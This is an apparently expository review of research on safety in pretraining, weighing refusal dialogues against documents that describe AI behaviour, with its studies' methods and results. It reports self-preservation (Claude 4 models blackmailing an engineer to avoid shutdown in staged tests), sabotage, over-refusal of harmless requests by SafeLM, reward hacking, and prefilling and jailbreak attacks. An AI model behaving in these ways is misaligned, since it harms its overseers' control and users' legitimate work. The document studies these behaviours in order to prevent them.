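# Demonstrated refusals versus described AI behavior in pretraining text

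## The same refusal written as a dialogue and as a description

Large language models learn much of their behavior from their training text, so a developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests can add either demonstrated refusals or descriptions of AI behavior. A demonstrated refusal is a dialogue in which one speaker turns down a harmful request from another, so training on it makes the model produce the refusal itself. A description, such as a news item about a chatbot that declined a request or a page of company policy, reports, narrates or prescribes what an AI does without placing the model in the speaker's position. Researchers have tried both, and they disagree about which is more effective and whether one should come before the other.

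### From base model to assistant

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, given the tokens before it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, it trains on books, news articles, code and forum threads. At each position, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that came next more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue text but has not been tuned to act as an assistant.

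Even a base model can answer questions to some degree. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the traditional method, which is to give the model a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", stop where the Assistant's turn begins, and let the model continue. The model then predicts what that character, the assistant persona, would write next. According to the paper, later training refines the persona but doesn't change this basic setup. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of good and bad behavior that a base model draws on when it plays such a character.

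Many developers now add a second stage, midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and provisionally defines it as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, that mixes specialized data with general text. During this phase the model still only predicts the next token. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example conversations. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes replies the model generates itself.

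*Olmo 3*, from Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (2025), describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion, and then training on another 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents, depending on model size, before post-training. The researchers deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the midtraining mix. Dialogue-like text can therefore enter training well before post-training, and a developer can add either a refusal written as dialogue or a description of one at any of these stages.

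Most companies still leave safety largely to post-training. The argument for starting earlier is that safety added late is fragile. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal et al., 2026) cites findings that safety post-training often changes only the first few tokens of a reply and that later training on harmless data can undo it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) reports the second problem in its own comparison model, which had ordinary pretraining followed by safety tuning. The model's rate of harmful answers nearly quadrupled after some further training on school mathematics. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) gives a different reason for starting early. Post-training cannot cover every situation, and the paper hypothesizes that in an uncovered one the model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an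 AI. The benefit of starting early is not assured, however. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of midtraining on documents about misaligned AIs tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning.

### What the training objective rewards

Pretraining and midtraining both minimize a quantity called the loss. For a document made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

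$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before position $t$. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.02, that token adds about 3.9 to the sum; at a probability of 0.5 it would add about 0.7. To lower the loss on a document, training has to make the document's own tokens more probable, each in the context that came before it.

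In pretraining, every token in a dialogue contributes to the loss, including the user's. Supervised fine-tuning commonly uses the same loss formula but leaves out most of the tokens. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) describes both versions; in its fine-tuning, only the assistant's tokens contribute to the loss, and the user's words serve as context. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) does the same for that model's plain chat version, computing the loss only on the assistant turns, and on all of them. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) instead trains on the user's turns, to build models that imitate users. Pretraining on a refusal dialogue therefore gives the model practice at writing the harmful request as well as the refusal, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same dialogue would train only the refusal.

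### Five ways to write one refusal

Suppose someone asks an AI system for help forging a prescription. A developer could write the system's refusal into training text in at least five forms.

1. A transcript. The user's turn reads, "My doctor won't renew my sleeping pills. Help me make a prescription the pharmacy will accept." The assistant's turn reads, "I can't help with forging a prescription. A pharmacist can tell you what your options are tonight."
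2. A story with quoted speech. "Dana typed, 'Make me a prescription the pharmacy will take.' The reply came at once. 'I can't help you forge one,' the assistant wrote, 'but the pharmacist can ring your doctor in the morning.' Dana shut the laptop."
3. A third-person report. "Last month a patient asked an AI system for help with forging a prescription. The system declined and suggested a call to the clinic."
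4. A general statement. "AI assistants decline requests to help forge prescriptions."
5. A policy passage with reasons. "An assistant should not help anyone forge a prescription. A prescription means that someone who knows the patient has checked the dose and the other medicines. A forgery removes that check, and the person most at risk is often the one asking."

These forms fall along a range, and the story is hard to classify. When the model reaches "I can't help you forge one", the request is already in its context, and it has to predict the refusal itself. Without Dana and the laptop, the story would be a transcript. A story with quoted speech therefore contains a demonstration, even if a researcher labels it a description. A policy passage can contain one too, if its writer adds a worked example.

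Published datasets also mix demonstration and description. Tice and colleagues generated research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries, all about AIs that face a risky choice. Such documents can range from quoted speech to general statements. Maini and colleagues, whose work is the main example of the demonstration approach, also rewrote refusal dialogues as educational articles, which belong near the policy end of that range. Hu, Wright and colleagues came closer to pure description in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Their documents discuss whether Anthropic's model Claude games its reward signal, but they excluded demonstrations of it.

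### Which probability each form raises

Applied to the five texts, the loss formula gives the following.

| Form | Context already on the page | Words that training makes more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The request, in the user's turn | The refusal, in the assistant's turn |
| Story with quoted speech | Narration and the quoted request | The quoted refusal, and then more narration |
| Third-person report | "...asked an AI system for help with forging a prescription. The system" | "declined" |
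| General statement | "AI assistants" | "decline requests to help forge prescriptions" |
| Policy passage | "An assistant should", and later the rule itself | "not help anyone forge a prescription", and later the reasons |

Write $q$ for the request and $r$ for the refusal, with tokens $r_1, r_2$ and so on. The part of the loss that comes from the assistant's turn in the transcript is

$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid q) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(r_i \mid q, r_{<i})$$

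When a real user later sends $q$, the model draws its reply from $p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)$. Apart from differences in wording and layout between the training dialogue and the live one, this is the same distribution in which training raised the probability of the refusal. The remaining question is how far a transcript's effect spreads to requests unlike those in the data.

Training on the report raises the probability of "declined" after a narrated request. The loss does not require $p_\theta(r \mid q)$ to change. The two probabilities depend on the same parameters, so raising one can affect the other, but a model could in principle become very good at predicting news about AI systems that refuse while still forging prescriptions for anyone who asks. The general statement is even less like the dialogue, and its effect depends on word order. Training on "AI assistants decline requests to help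 forge prescriptions" raises the probability of "decline" after "AI assistants", before any request has appeared, whereas "Asked to forge a prescription, an AI assistant declines" puts the request first.

A description of AI systems declining a request can change the model's own replies only if the model treats the assistant whose turn it is writing as one of those systems and turns the fact about declining into the words of a refusal. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, which means acting on, or drawing conclusions from, facts that were in the training data but are not in the prompt. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives a demanding definition, in which a model reasons out of context if a training document $d$ influences its output on a prompt $x$, and seeing how $d$ and $x$ are related takes real understanding of both. In the paper's tests,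 a model had to imitate made-up chatbots, including one that answers in German, after training on descriptions of them but no examples. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes some working out when none of the working appears in the model's context, and notes that other definitions exist.

Marks and colleagues explain why this might work. If the assistant is a character that the model has to predict, then a description of how that character behaves is evidence about it, just as an example of its behavior is. A document can then change the character without including any of its dialogue. This makes the effect plausible but does not establish how large it is or when it appears.

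Researchers sometimes call demonstrations "first-person" data and descriptions "third-person" data. These labels are useful as long as "first-person" refers to whose turn the model is producing, not to the pronoun. "This service cannot help with forged prescriptions" has no "I", but it is a demonstrated refusal when it appears in the assistant's turn after the request. "People sometimes asked me to forge prescriptions, and I always said no" is a description when it appears in an AI's memoir, even though it uses "I". The speaker also doesn't need to be named "Assistant". In RefuseWeb, the refusal dataset that Maini and colleagues built, some speakers have personal names or roles such as student and teacher.

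Kutasov and colleagues converted documents about Claude's values into chats in which a user asks about those values and the assistant explains them. The assistant describes its own behavior, but there is no harmful request for it to refuse. These chats have the format of a demonstration and the content of a description, so an experiment that changes both format and content at once cannot separate their effects.

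*Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) draws a similar contrast. Its "demonstrations" were chats in which the assistant refused to give medical advice about ailing body parts but answered questions about broken objects. Its "descriptions" were statements that questions about a particular body part or object should be answered, or should be refused, and the model trained on each statement as the completion of an empty prompt. Because no question comes before a description in that format, it cannot directly train the model's reply to a question.

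### Synthetic documents and the measures

Descriptions of the right kind are scarce on the web, so researchers have language models write them. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model further on machine-written articles, stories and reports that resemble pretraining text, using the same next-token loss as pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, applied SDF to a base model and then fine-tuned it on a small, general set of chats so that it could hold a conversation. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that SDF often, but not always, implants what they regard as genuine beliefs.

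The attack success rate, one of the two main measures, is the share of harmful prompts to which a model gives harmful output, so lower is safer. Maini and colleagues measured it on the base model, after instruction tuning, and after benign fine-tuning. Benign fine-tuning is later training on harmless data, in this case grade-school arithmetic problems, which can weaken refusals as a side effect. A base model does not reliably treat text as a request, so the researchers gave it the opening of a harmful passage and checked whether it continued. The base-model figure is therefore not quite a refusal rate. Sam and colleagues also ran a harder version of the test, with character strings that an algorithm had optimized to make each model comply.

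The misalignment rate is the share of test scenarios in which a model chooses the harmful or disloyal action. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, a model designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. They varied the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers, since small models are sensitive to both. A model that chose at random would score 50%. Kutasov and colleagues use the same term for a more demanding test, in which the model acts inside a staged scenario where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Neither test includes a user asking for help with a forged prescription. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, noting that their documents target deception and power-seeking while the safety data in their post-training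 targets misuse by users.

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so testers also measure over-refusal, which is how often a model declines harmless requests. The over-refusal rate depends on which harmless requests a tester picks. Maini and colleagues drew 300 from a collection of requests that sound harmful but aren't, whereas Sam and colleagues used everyday instructions, which a model is less likely to refuse by mistake. In both studies, another model judged the responses and counted partial as well as full refusals.

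The main studies therefore differ in the text they added, the stage at which they added it, and what they counted afterwards.

| Study | Text added | Model and stage | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | Refusal dialogues, moral-education articles, rewritten harmful web text | 1.7 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Attack success rate, over-refusal |
| Sam and colleagues | The same kinds of text, introduced at different points | 1.7 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Attack success rate, over-refusal |
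| Tice and colleagues | Documents about AIs that behave well or badly | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch and midtrained | Misalignment rate on two-option questions |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitution documents, stories, chat demonstrations | Claude models or their base model, fine-tuned | Misalignment rate in staged scenarios |
| Hu and colleagues | Documents about reward hacking | Pretrained models, further trained with SDF | Reward hacking |
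| Meinke and Evans | Refusals of medical advice, and statements about when to give it | A finished chat model, fine-tuned | Odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" as the first word |

### Three positions

Maini and colleagues demonstrate refusals by putting refusal dialogues into the pretraining data, so that the model learns to decline from the start and the behavior is harder to remove later. Tice and colleagues use description, adding documents in which AI systems behave well so that the base model already expects an AI assistant to behave well when post-training begins. Kutasov and colleagues use description and then demonstration. They train first on stories and on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written statement of how the model should behave and why), then on conversations that put the constitution into practice, and finally with reinforcement learning.

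## The case for refusals shown in dialogue

The simplest argument for demonstrations is that they give a model practice at writing refusals, which it will have to do when it receives a harmful request in deployment. Unlike descriptions, demonstrations don't require out-of-context reasoning, so they should work even in a model too small to apply a fact about AI systems to its own replies.

Dialogues also show explicitly which requests an AI should refuse. The statement "AI assistants decline harmful requests" doesn't specify which requests are harmful, whereas a large set of dialogues shows refusals of many particular requests. Maini and colleagues describe their refusal data as setting hard boundaries where the dialogue has to stop.

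They put the dialogues into pretraining because, they argue, "alignment is not unlearning". In their view, post-training redirects or suppresses harmful behavior that a model learned from web text but doesn't remove it. Under their Outer Onion Hypothesis, post-training can peel off unsafe behavior near the surface, but not what the model learned early in pretraining.

The argument is weakest on breadth, because training a model to refuse one request may not help it refuse a very different one. A refusal dataset therefore has to cover many kinds of harm. Maini and colleagues addressed this by drawing their requests from the harmful parts of the web.

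### From harmful web pages to refusals

Each page first gets a harm score from 0 to 5. A page with a 0 suits any audience. A 1 allows a "damn" or a mention of alcohol, and a 3 covers group stereotypes and moderate violence. A 4 covers slurs, extremist views and detailed medical or financial advice that could hurt someone, and a 5 covers threats and instructions for illegal acts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored a sample of pages from FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, and the researchers trained a lightweight classifier on those scores. They ran it alongside Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model that applied the same scale, and kept the higher score.

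Keeping the higher score catches more harmful pages but also produces more false alarms. In the researchers' own test, about a quarter of the pages that the combined method placed at 4 or 5 had a 0 from GPT-4o-mini. (One model that they tried and passed over gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.)

Pages scored 0 stayed as they were. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, rewrote the pages scored 1 to 3 so that every sentence would be safe even out of context. The researchers used twelve prompts for different formats, including podcasts, textbook chapters and chats between friends. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, has more than 100 billion tokens. A page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains it. Some of the rewritten text is therefore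 dialogue too, but the speakers answer difficult questions.

The pages scored 4 or 5 became RefuseWeb. For each one, a language model wrote a conversation in which a "User" asks for something related to the page, such as malware, a fraud or someone's private information, and an "Assistant" declines. The prompt set five rules for the reply:

1. Acknowledge the request without judging the person.
2. State clearly that the assistant can't fulfill it.
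3. Explain briefly why the request is inappropriate or harmful.
4. Offer a constructive alternative where there is one.
5. Stay respectful throughout.

Under these rules, an AI asked for a forged prescription would decline, explain that a forgery bypasses the person who checks the dose, and suggest calling the clinic. The third rule may be especially important, since Kutasov and colleagues later found that demonstrations without reasons generalize weakly.

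The researchers then replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names and occupations to make the data more varied and realistic. The model is therefore trained on refusals by many different speakers, which could help or hurt depending on which characters it draws on when it plays an assistant.

Moral Education, the companion dataset, reuses the same dialogues. Llama 3.1 8B turned each one into a short educational article like those on an ethics blog or a site about good conduct online. The prompt specified the third person and a focus on the ethical principle rather than the exchange between the two speakers. The dialogue about the forged prescription might become an article on why prescriptions need a doctor's approval, with no assistant in it. Moral Education therefore teaches ethics without describing how AI systems behave. Maini and colleagues have released both datasets.

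### What each kind of text added

Maini and colleagues trained a series of 1.7-billion-parameter models from scratch, adding one kind of text at a time to measure what each contributed. They then instruction-tuned every model on data that included safety examples, and followed this with benign fine-tuning on school arithmetic. They measured the attack success rate on standard sets of harmful requests, so this experiment does test whether models refuse users.

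| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after benign fine-tuning | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% | |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| Plus Moral Education | 23.0% | −2.1 points |

Removing harmful pages made the model less safe. The researchers argue that a model never trained on unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Sam and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, found something similar at an earlier stage, where the base model trained only on safe data was the least safe of those they compared. Both results support the idea that a model needs practice responding to harmful material. However, rewritten pages also provide some of that practice, and they produced the largest single drop in the table.

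The first version of the paper contains an error about the last row. In the text, Maini and colleagues call moral education the largest gain and give the final rate as 20.0%, but their charts of this experiment and of their main results both show 23.0%. Even with a final rate of 20.0%, the last step would lower the rate by only 5.1 points, less than either rewriting or refusals. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, they combine refusals and moral reasoning into one step and report only the overall drop, from 38.8% to 8.4%.

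It is tempting to conclude from 8.5 points against 2.1 that dialogues work about four times as well as articles. But the experiment can't rank them, because it added them in only one order. Write $A$ for the attack success rate, $W$ for the data with rewritten pages, $R$ for the refusal dialogues and $M$ for the Moral Education articles. The researchers measured

$$A(W) = 33.6, \quad A(W, R) = 25.1, \quad A(W, R, M) = 23.0$$

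but reported no value for $A(W, M)$, the rate with articles and no dialogues. Suppose it were 24%. The articles would then have removed 9.6 points when added first, and the dialogues only 1.0 after them. If it were 32%, the articles would have removed 1.6 points and the dialogues 9.0. The ranking depends on whether $A(W, M)$ is above or below 25.1%, so one more training run would go a long way toward settling it for these two datasets.

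Order is especially important here because the articles are rewrites of the dialogues, with the same harms and the same reasons, so a model that has already trained on the dialogues has less to learn from the articles. The missing run would compare refusal dialogues with lessons in ethics, not with descriptions of AI behavior, because the articles contain no such descriptions.

### Results at each stage of training

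The drop to 8.4% in the abstract depends on a further method. During pretraining, the researchers inserted a warning tag at random in unsafe passages, at about 5% of positions. When the model answered, they used an algorithm called SafeBeam. It keeps several candidate continuations, checks how likely the warning tag is to come next in each one, discards the half where it is most likely, and continues with the most probable of the rest. The table gives attack success rates with and without SafeBeam.

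| | Base model | After instruction tuning | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Maini and colleagues emphasize the drop from 44.1% to 11.6% in base models as evidence that safety pretraining works before any safety tuning. Without SafeBeam, the drop is from 44.1% to 28.8%. That is still large, but it came from the whole package of training text, and there is no separate base-model figure for the refusal dialogues. The figures also aren't quite refusal rates, because the base-model test uses harmful openings instead of requests.

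After instruction tuning, the three versions are almost indistinguishable, so a developer who tested only the finished chat models would have seen little reason to change pretraining. The difference reappears after the arithmetic training, when the ordinary model's rate rises from 1.6% to 38.8%. The researchers describe this as nearly quadrupling, but the figures in their chart show a roughly 24-fold increase. They also call the increase in their safety-pretrained models marginal, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 0.7% to 23.0% under ordinary decoding. Safety pretraining reduced the damage from benign fine-tuning but did not prevent most of it.

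If early practice makes refusals durable, they should work best when present from the first token. Sam and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education at the start, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%, and used only safe data until then. With ordinary decoding, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and a start at about 20% held up best after benign fine-tuning. Starting at zero was best only with SafeBeam. The researchers suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language and facts first. Models with later starts also saw fewer safety tokens in total, so the amount of safety text alone can't explain the findings. They weaken the claim that refusals have to be present from the beginning, but they don't isolate the effect of refusals, because the researchers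 moved all the safety text together.

### Practicing a verdict instead of a reply

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, agree that cleaning the data is not enough, but they trained the model to produce something other than a refusal. Part of their evidence comes from an invented medical world in which drugs cause good or bad outcomes. Asking what a drug does counts as harmless, but asking which drug would cause heart failure counts as harmful. They trained small models (135 million parameters) from scratch, removing every text that went from a bad outcome to the drug that causes it but keeping texts that went from drug to outcome.

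The models could still work backwards to the harmful answers. After post-training, all of them refused direct requests, but when the researchers supplied the first word or marker of the answer, the filtered model gave the harmful answer 30.6% of the time. The model trained on harmful texts rewritten as warnings did so 43.0% of the time. Removing all mention of bad outcomes brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. These results count against relying on filtering or rewriting alone, but they provide little evidence about RefuseWeb, because the researchers didn't try adding refusal dialogues to this world's pretraining text.

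Their own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, inserts a short judgment at regular intervals in ordinary pretraining text. The researchers split each document into segments of up to about 100 words, keeping sentences whole where possible. A small classifier labeled each segment "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. They placed the label between two markers after the segment, and followed each "Unsafe" label with the token that ends a document. A model trained on such text learns to check what it has just written and to stop if the label is "Unsafe". In the medical world, this reduced the rate of harmful answers to 7.6%, while accuracy on harmless questions stayed at 75.0%.

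The reflections are closer to demonstrations than to descriptions under the training objective. Training makes the model more likely to output "Unsafe" after a harmful passage and then stop, which is what it will need to do later. The text doesn't describe how an AI behaves. But the reflections train the model to give a verdict on all kinds of text, most of it harmless, whereas RefuseWeb trains it to reply politely to a harmful request.

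In a test on real text, Li and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages and gave the base models the same harmful openings that Maini and colleagues had used. The attack success rate was 9.89% with ordinary pretraining and 2.92% with reflections. A variant that added a short hint to each reflection, linking one segment to the next, had a rate of 1.01%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 28.8% and 11.6% from safety pretraining, because the two teams trained on different mixtures and amounts of text, and the ordinary base model's rate was 9.89% in Li and colleagues' study but 44.1% in the safety pretraining study. Each study improved on its own baseline, but neither shows that verdicts work better than refusal dialogues.

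Li and colleagues also separated practice in pretraining from practice in post-training. They used a prefilling attack, in which an attacker writes the first characters of a compliant answer and the model has to continue from there.

| Where the reflections appeared | Unsafe answers under the prefilling attack |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.24% |
| Pretraining only | 65.45% |
| Post-training only | 17.68% |
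| Both | 7.47% |

Reflections in pretraining helped the base model, but after post-training they had an effect only if post-training continued the same habit. In that case, they cut the remaining failures by more than half. The researchers attribute this to the large difference between pretraining text and post-training chats. This is a problem for the simplest argument for demonstrations, which assumes that practice carries straight over to deployment. Refusal dialogues may have an advantage because ordinary safety tuning already consists of requests and refusals. However, Maini and colleagues gave all their models safety tuning, so they didn't test the dialogues without it.

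More frequent reflections also seem to have helped. In smaller models, with 360 million parameters, the rate of unsafe answers under the same attack was 21.21% with a reflection every 100 words and 33.03% with one every 1,000, although it didn't rise steadily in between.

### Do the dialogues cause over-refusal?

A model trained on refusals may learn to refuse too much. Dialogues can show an explicit boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer only if they include examples of both, and RefuseWeb contains only refusals. The rewritten pages may supply some of the missing examples, since they include conversations in which someone answers a question about a sensitive subject.

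Maini and colleagues found that their safety-pretrained model gave more helpful answers than the ordinary model on PHTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. They concluded that the method did not appear to increase over-refusal, but in the paper's introduction they concede "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal". Sam and colleagues found slightly better compliance with everyday instructions from Alpaca when safety text entered pretraining earlier. But with SafeBeam, earlier safety text led to somewhat more refusals, though the remaining answers were more often helpful.

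Li and colleagues reached a much less favorable conclusion about SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues built with this method. SafeLM was helpful on 88.66% of 300 Alpaca requests, against 93.67% for an ordinary model and 96.00% for one trained with reflections. On IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, SafeLM scored 13.12% under strict marking and the ordinary model 27.36%. Li and colleagues blame severe over-refusal. In their examples, SafeLM declined to write a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style, on the grounds that the style was inappropriate for a trip to Japan, and refused to write an advertisement for diapers. Both replies say that the model can't help, give a reason and offer an alternative, as the RefuseWeb rules require.

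These examples show that SafeLM refuses some harmless requests for absurd reasons, but they don't show that the pretraining dialogues are the cause. The ordinary model in this comparison had different instruction tuning and about a sixth as much pretraining text, and either difference could affect the scores. SafeLM did better when a judge compared each model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. It won 38% of the time and the ordinary model won 23.33%, so SafeLM's answers were often good when it gave them. Maini et al. and Sam et al. kept instruction tuning essentially the same across their models, which makes their comparisons better evidence about pretraining. But their tests are narrower, and a model can do well on sensitive-sounding questions while still refusing odd but harmless ones.

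If many pages scored 4 or 5 for harm are harmless, some RefuseWeb conversations may show an assistant refusing something it should have answered, which could increase over-refusal. Maini and colleagues already have the models needed to check this, because their step-by-step experiment includes models trained just before and just after the refusal dialogues were added. But they reported over-refusal only for the full method compared with ordinary pretraining.

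## The case for documents and stories about AI behavior

A refusal dataset can only cover requests that somebody thought to include. A model that works on its own, reading email and running code, will also face choices that involve no harmful request. The main argument for descriptions of AI behavior is that they can influence these choices too. A base model learns from text what AI systems are like, and this shapes its later behavior in situations that safety training barely covers. Text about well-behaved AIs changes what the model learns, so the benefit should extend to cases no developer foresaw.

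### What a model falls back on

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in staged scenarios to prevent their own shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues considered two main explanations. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, or it might have done too little to discourage behavior already present in the pretrained model. They now think the behavior came largely from the pretrained model. Almost all of Claude 4's alignment training used chats in which the model had no tools, whereas in the blackmail scenario it reads a company's email and acts on it. When they ran a scaled-down version of post-training on a smaller model, the misalignment rate fell only slightly and soon leveled off.

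In the technical version of their post, Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story and predicts what an AI would do next. This is supported by a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a random name instead of "Claude". The model seems to associate its safety-trained character with the name, although it still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude.

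The view of the assistant as a character, which Marks and colleagues set out, gives a simple way to write this down. For a prompt $x$ and possible characters $c$,

$$p(\text{harm} \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\; p(\text{harm} \mid c, x)$$

Here $p(c \mid x)$ is the weight the model gives to a character, and the other factor is how often that character does harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one character is a safety-trained assistant that never blackmails anyone and the other is a stock fictional AI that blackmails people 90% of the time. If the assistant has a weight of 0.99 in an ordinary chat, the blackmail rate is under 1%. If an unfamiliar scenario lowers that weight to 0.3, the rate is 63%. More safety training on similar scenarios would raise the assistant's weight. Stories about good AIs would instead change the stock character. If it blackmailed people only 30% of the time,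 the rate in the unfamiliar scenario would be 21%, without any training on that scenario.

Much of what people write about AI, including safety research and science fiction, concerns AIs that deceive their makers or seize power. By the same reasoning, training on such text could make a model more likely to behave that way. Tice and colleagues call this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment, a term they take from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

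Anthropic has endorsed a version of the hypothesis. In a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced Claude's blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. This claim goes further than its published experiments, because Kutasov and colleagues didn't pretrain a model without such text to see whether the blackmail went away. Turner is more cautious, saying in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that self-fulfilling misalignment is still "pretty hypothetical".

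Descriptions can also include motives and reasons that a short refusal leaves out. An assistant that declines to forge a prescription might explain itself in one sentence. A story can describe the assistant noticing that the patient sounds desperate, wondering whether a refusal would be cruel, and working out what could go wrong with the pills. Kutasov and colleagues chose fiction partly because narration can show a character's inner state and decision-making along with the action.

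*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that a model can quickly pick up patterns tied to one context from question-and-answer pairs, but has to extract higher-level concepts from unstructured documents. If that is right, lessons from documents should generalize better.

### Pretraining on good and bad AIs

Tice and colleagues ran the most direct test of the hypothesis. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, which included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to train the models on the test's format.

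The researchers trained one model on the ordinary data. For another, they used a blocklist to remove documents about AI, matching terms such as "HAL 9000" and "OpenAI" and combinations such as "robot" with "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, some of it neutral, including a news report on a public discussion of military AI ethics. They trained two more models on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which described AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens at each stage, or 5 billion in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining.

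The documents were based on the scenarios used in the test. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety, and it wrote 2,671 two-option scenarios based on the risks in them. For each scenario, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI makes the good choice and about as many in which it makes the bad one. In every genre, the researchers prompted the models to explain why the AI acted as it did, why it wouldn't take the alternative, and how its preferences led to the decision. In one film summary, an AI named Lumen designs its own successors and decides to put their values ahead of their power.

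Some of the good examples are odd. One lecture praises an AI for rejecting a foreign government's offer of computing power, but this AI has already copied itself to outside servers. The lecture also praises its wish to stay autonomous. In a science fiction passage, an escaped AI gives up its plans for conquest and decides to think before committing to any future.

The base model trained on unmodified data chose the misaligned option on 45% of the questions. Filtering text about AI out of the pretraining data lowered this to 31%. Adding examples of AI behaving badly raised it to 51%, and adding examples of AI behaving well lowered it to 9%.

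The researchers also held back 1,503 questions that Claude had written from the chapters of an AI safety textbook, and generated no documents for them. Good examples lowered the rate on these questions from 40% to 6%, filtering lowered it to 22%, and bad examples left it at 40%. These results are much stronger evidence that good examples help than that bad ones hurt. The filtering result is some evidence that ordinary web text about AI does harm, but the blocklist also removed neutral text, so stories about evil AIs may not be the cause.

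### After post-training, and with later starts

All the models then had the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference training on about 270,000 pairs of replies. The researchers tested them with several system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation), including one that called the model "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". They also trained other versions on the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only during an extra billion tokens of training afterwards. The table gives misalignment rates on the 2,671 questions that had matching documents.

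| Text about AI | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, helpful-honest-harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
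| Good examples in the extra billion tokens only | 1% | 15% | 9% |

With the helpful-honest-harmless prompt, the model trained with good examples throughout chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, while the ordinary model chose it 34% of the time. This difference remained even though both models had the same post-training.

When the bad examples were present throughout, the post-trained model behaved better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what self-fulfilling misalignment predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. That would fit Maini and colleagues' finding that removing harmful pages made a model less safe. But bad examples that appeared only in midtraining left the post-trained model worse behaved than the ordinary one. So the timing of the documents can reverse their effect, and Tice and colleagues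 acknowledge that they can't yet explain why.

The researchers conclude that, for good examples, midtraining alone captures most of the benefit, though their figures support this better with some system prompts than with others. Midtraining alone produced about four fifths of the improvement that came from good examples throughout when the helpful-honest-harmless prompt was used, and about half with no system prompt. Still, it used roughly a tenth as much synthetic text, and a developer can apply it to an existing model without repeating pretraining. The text is also cheap, since generating about a billion tokens cost around $500.

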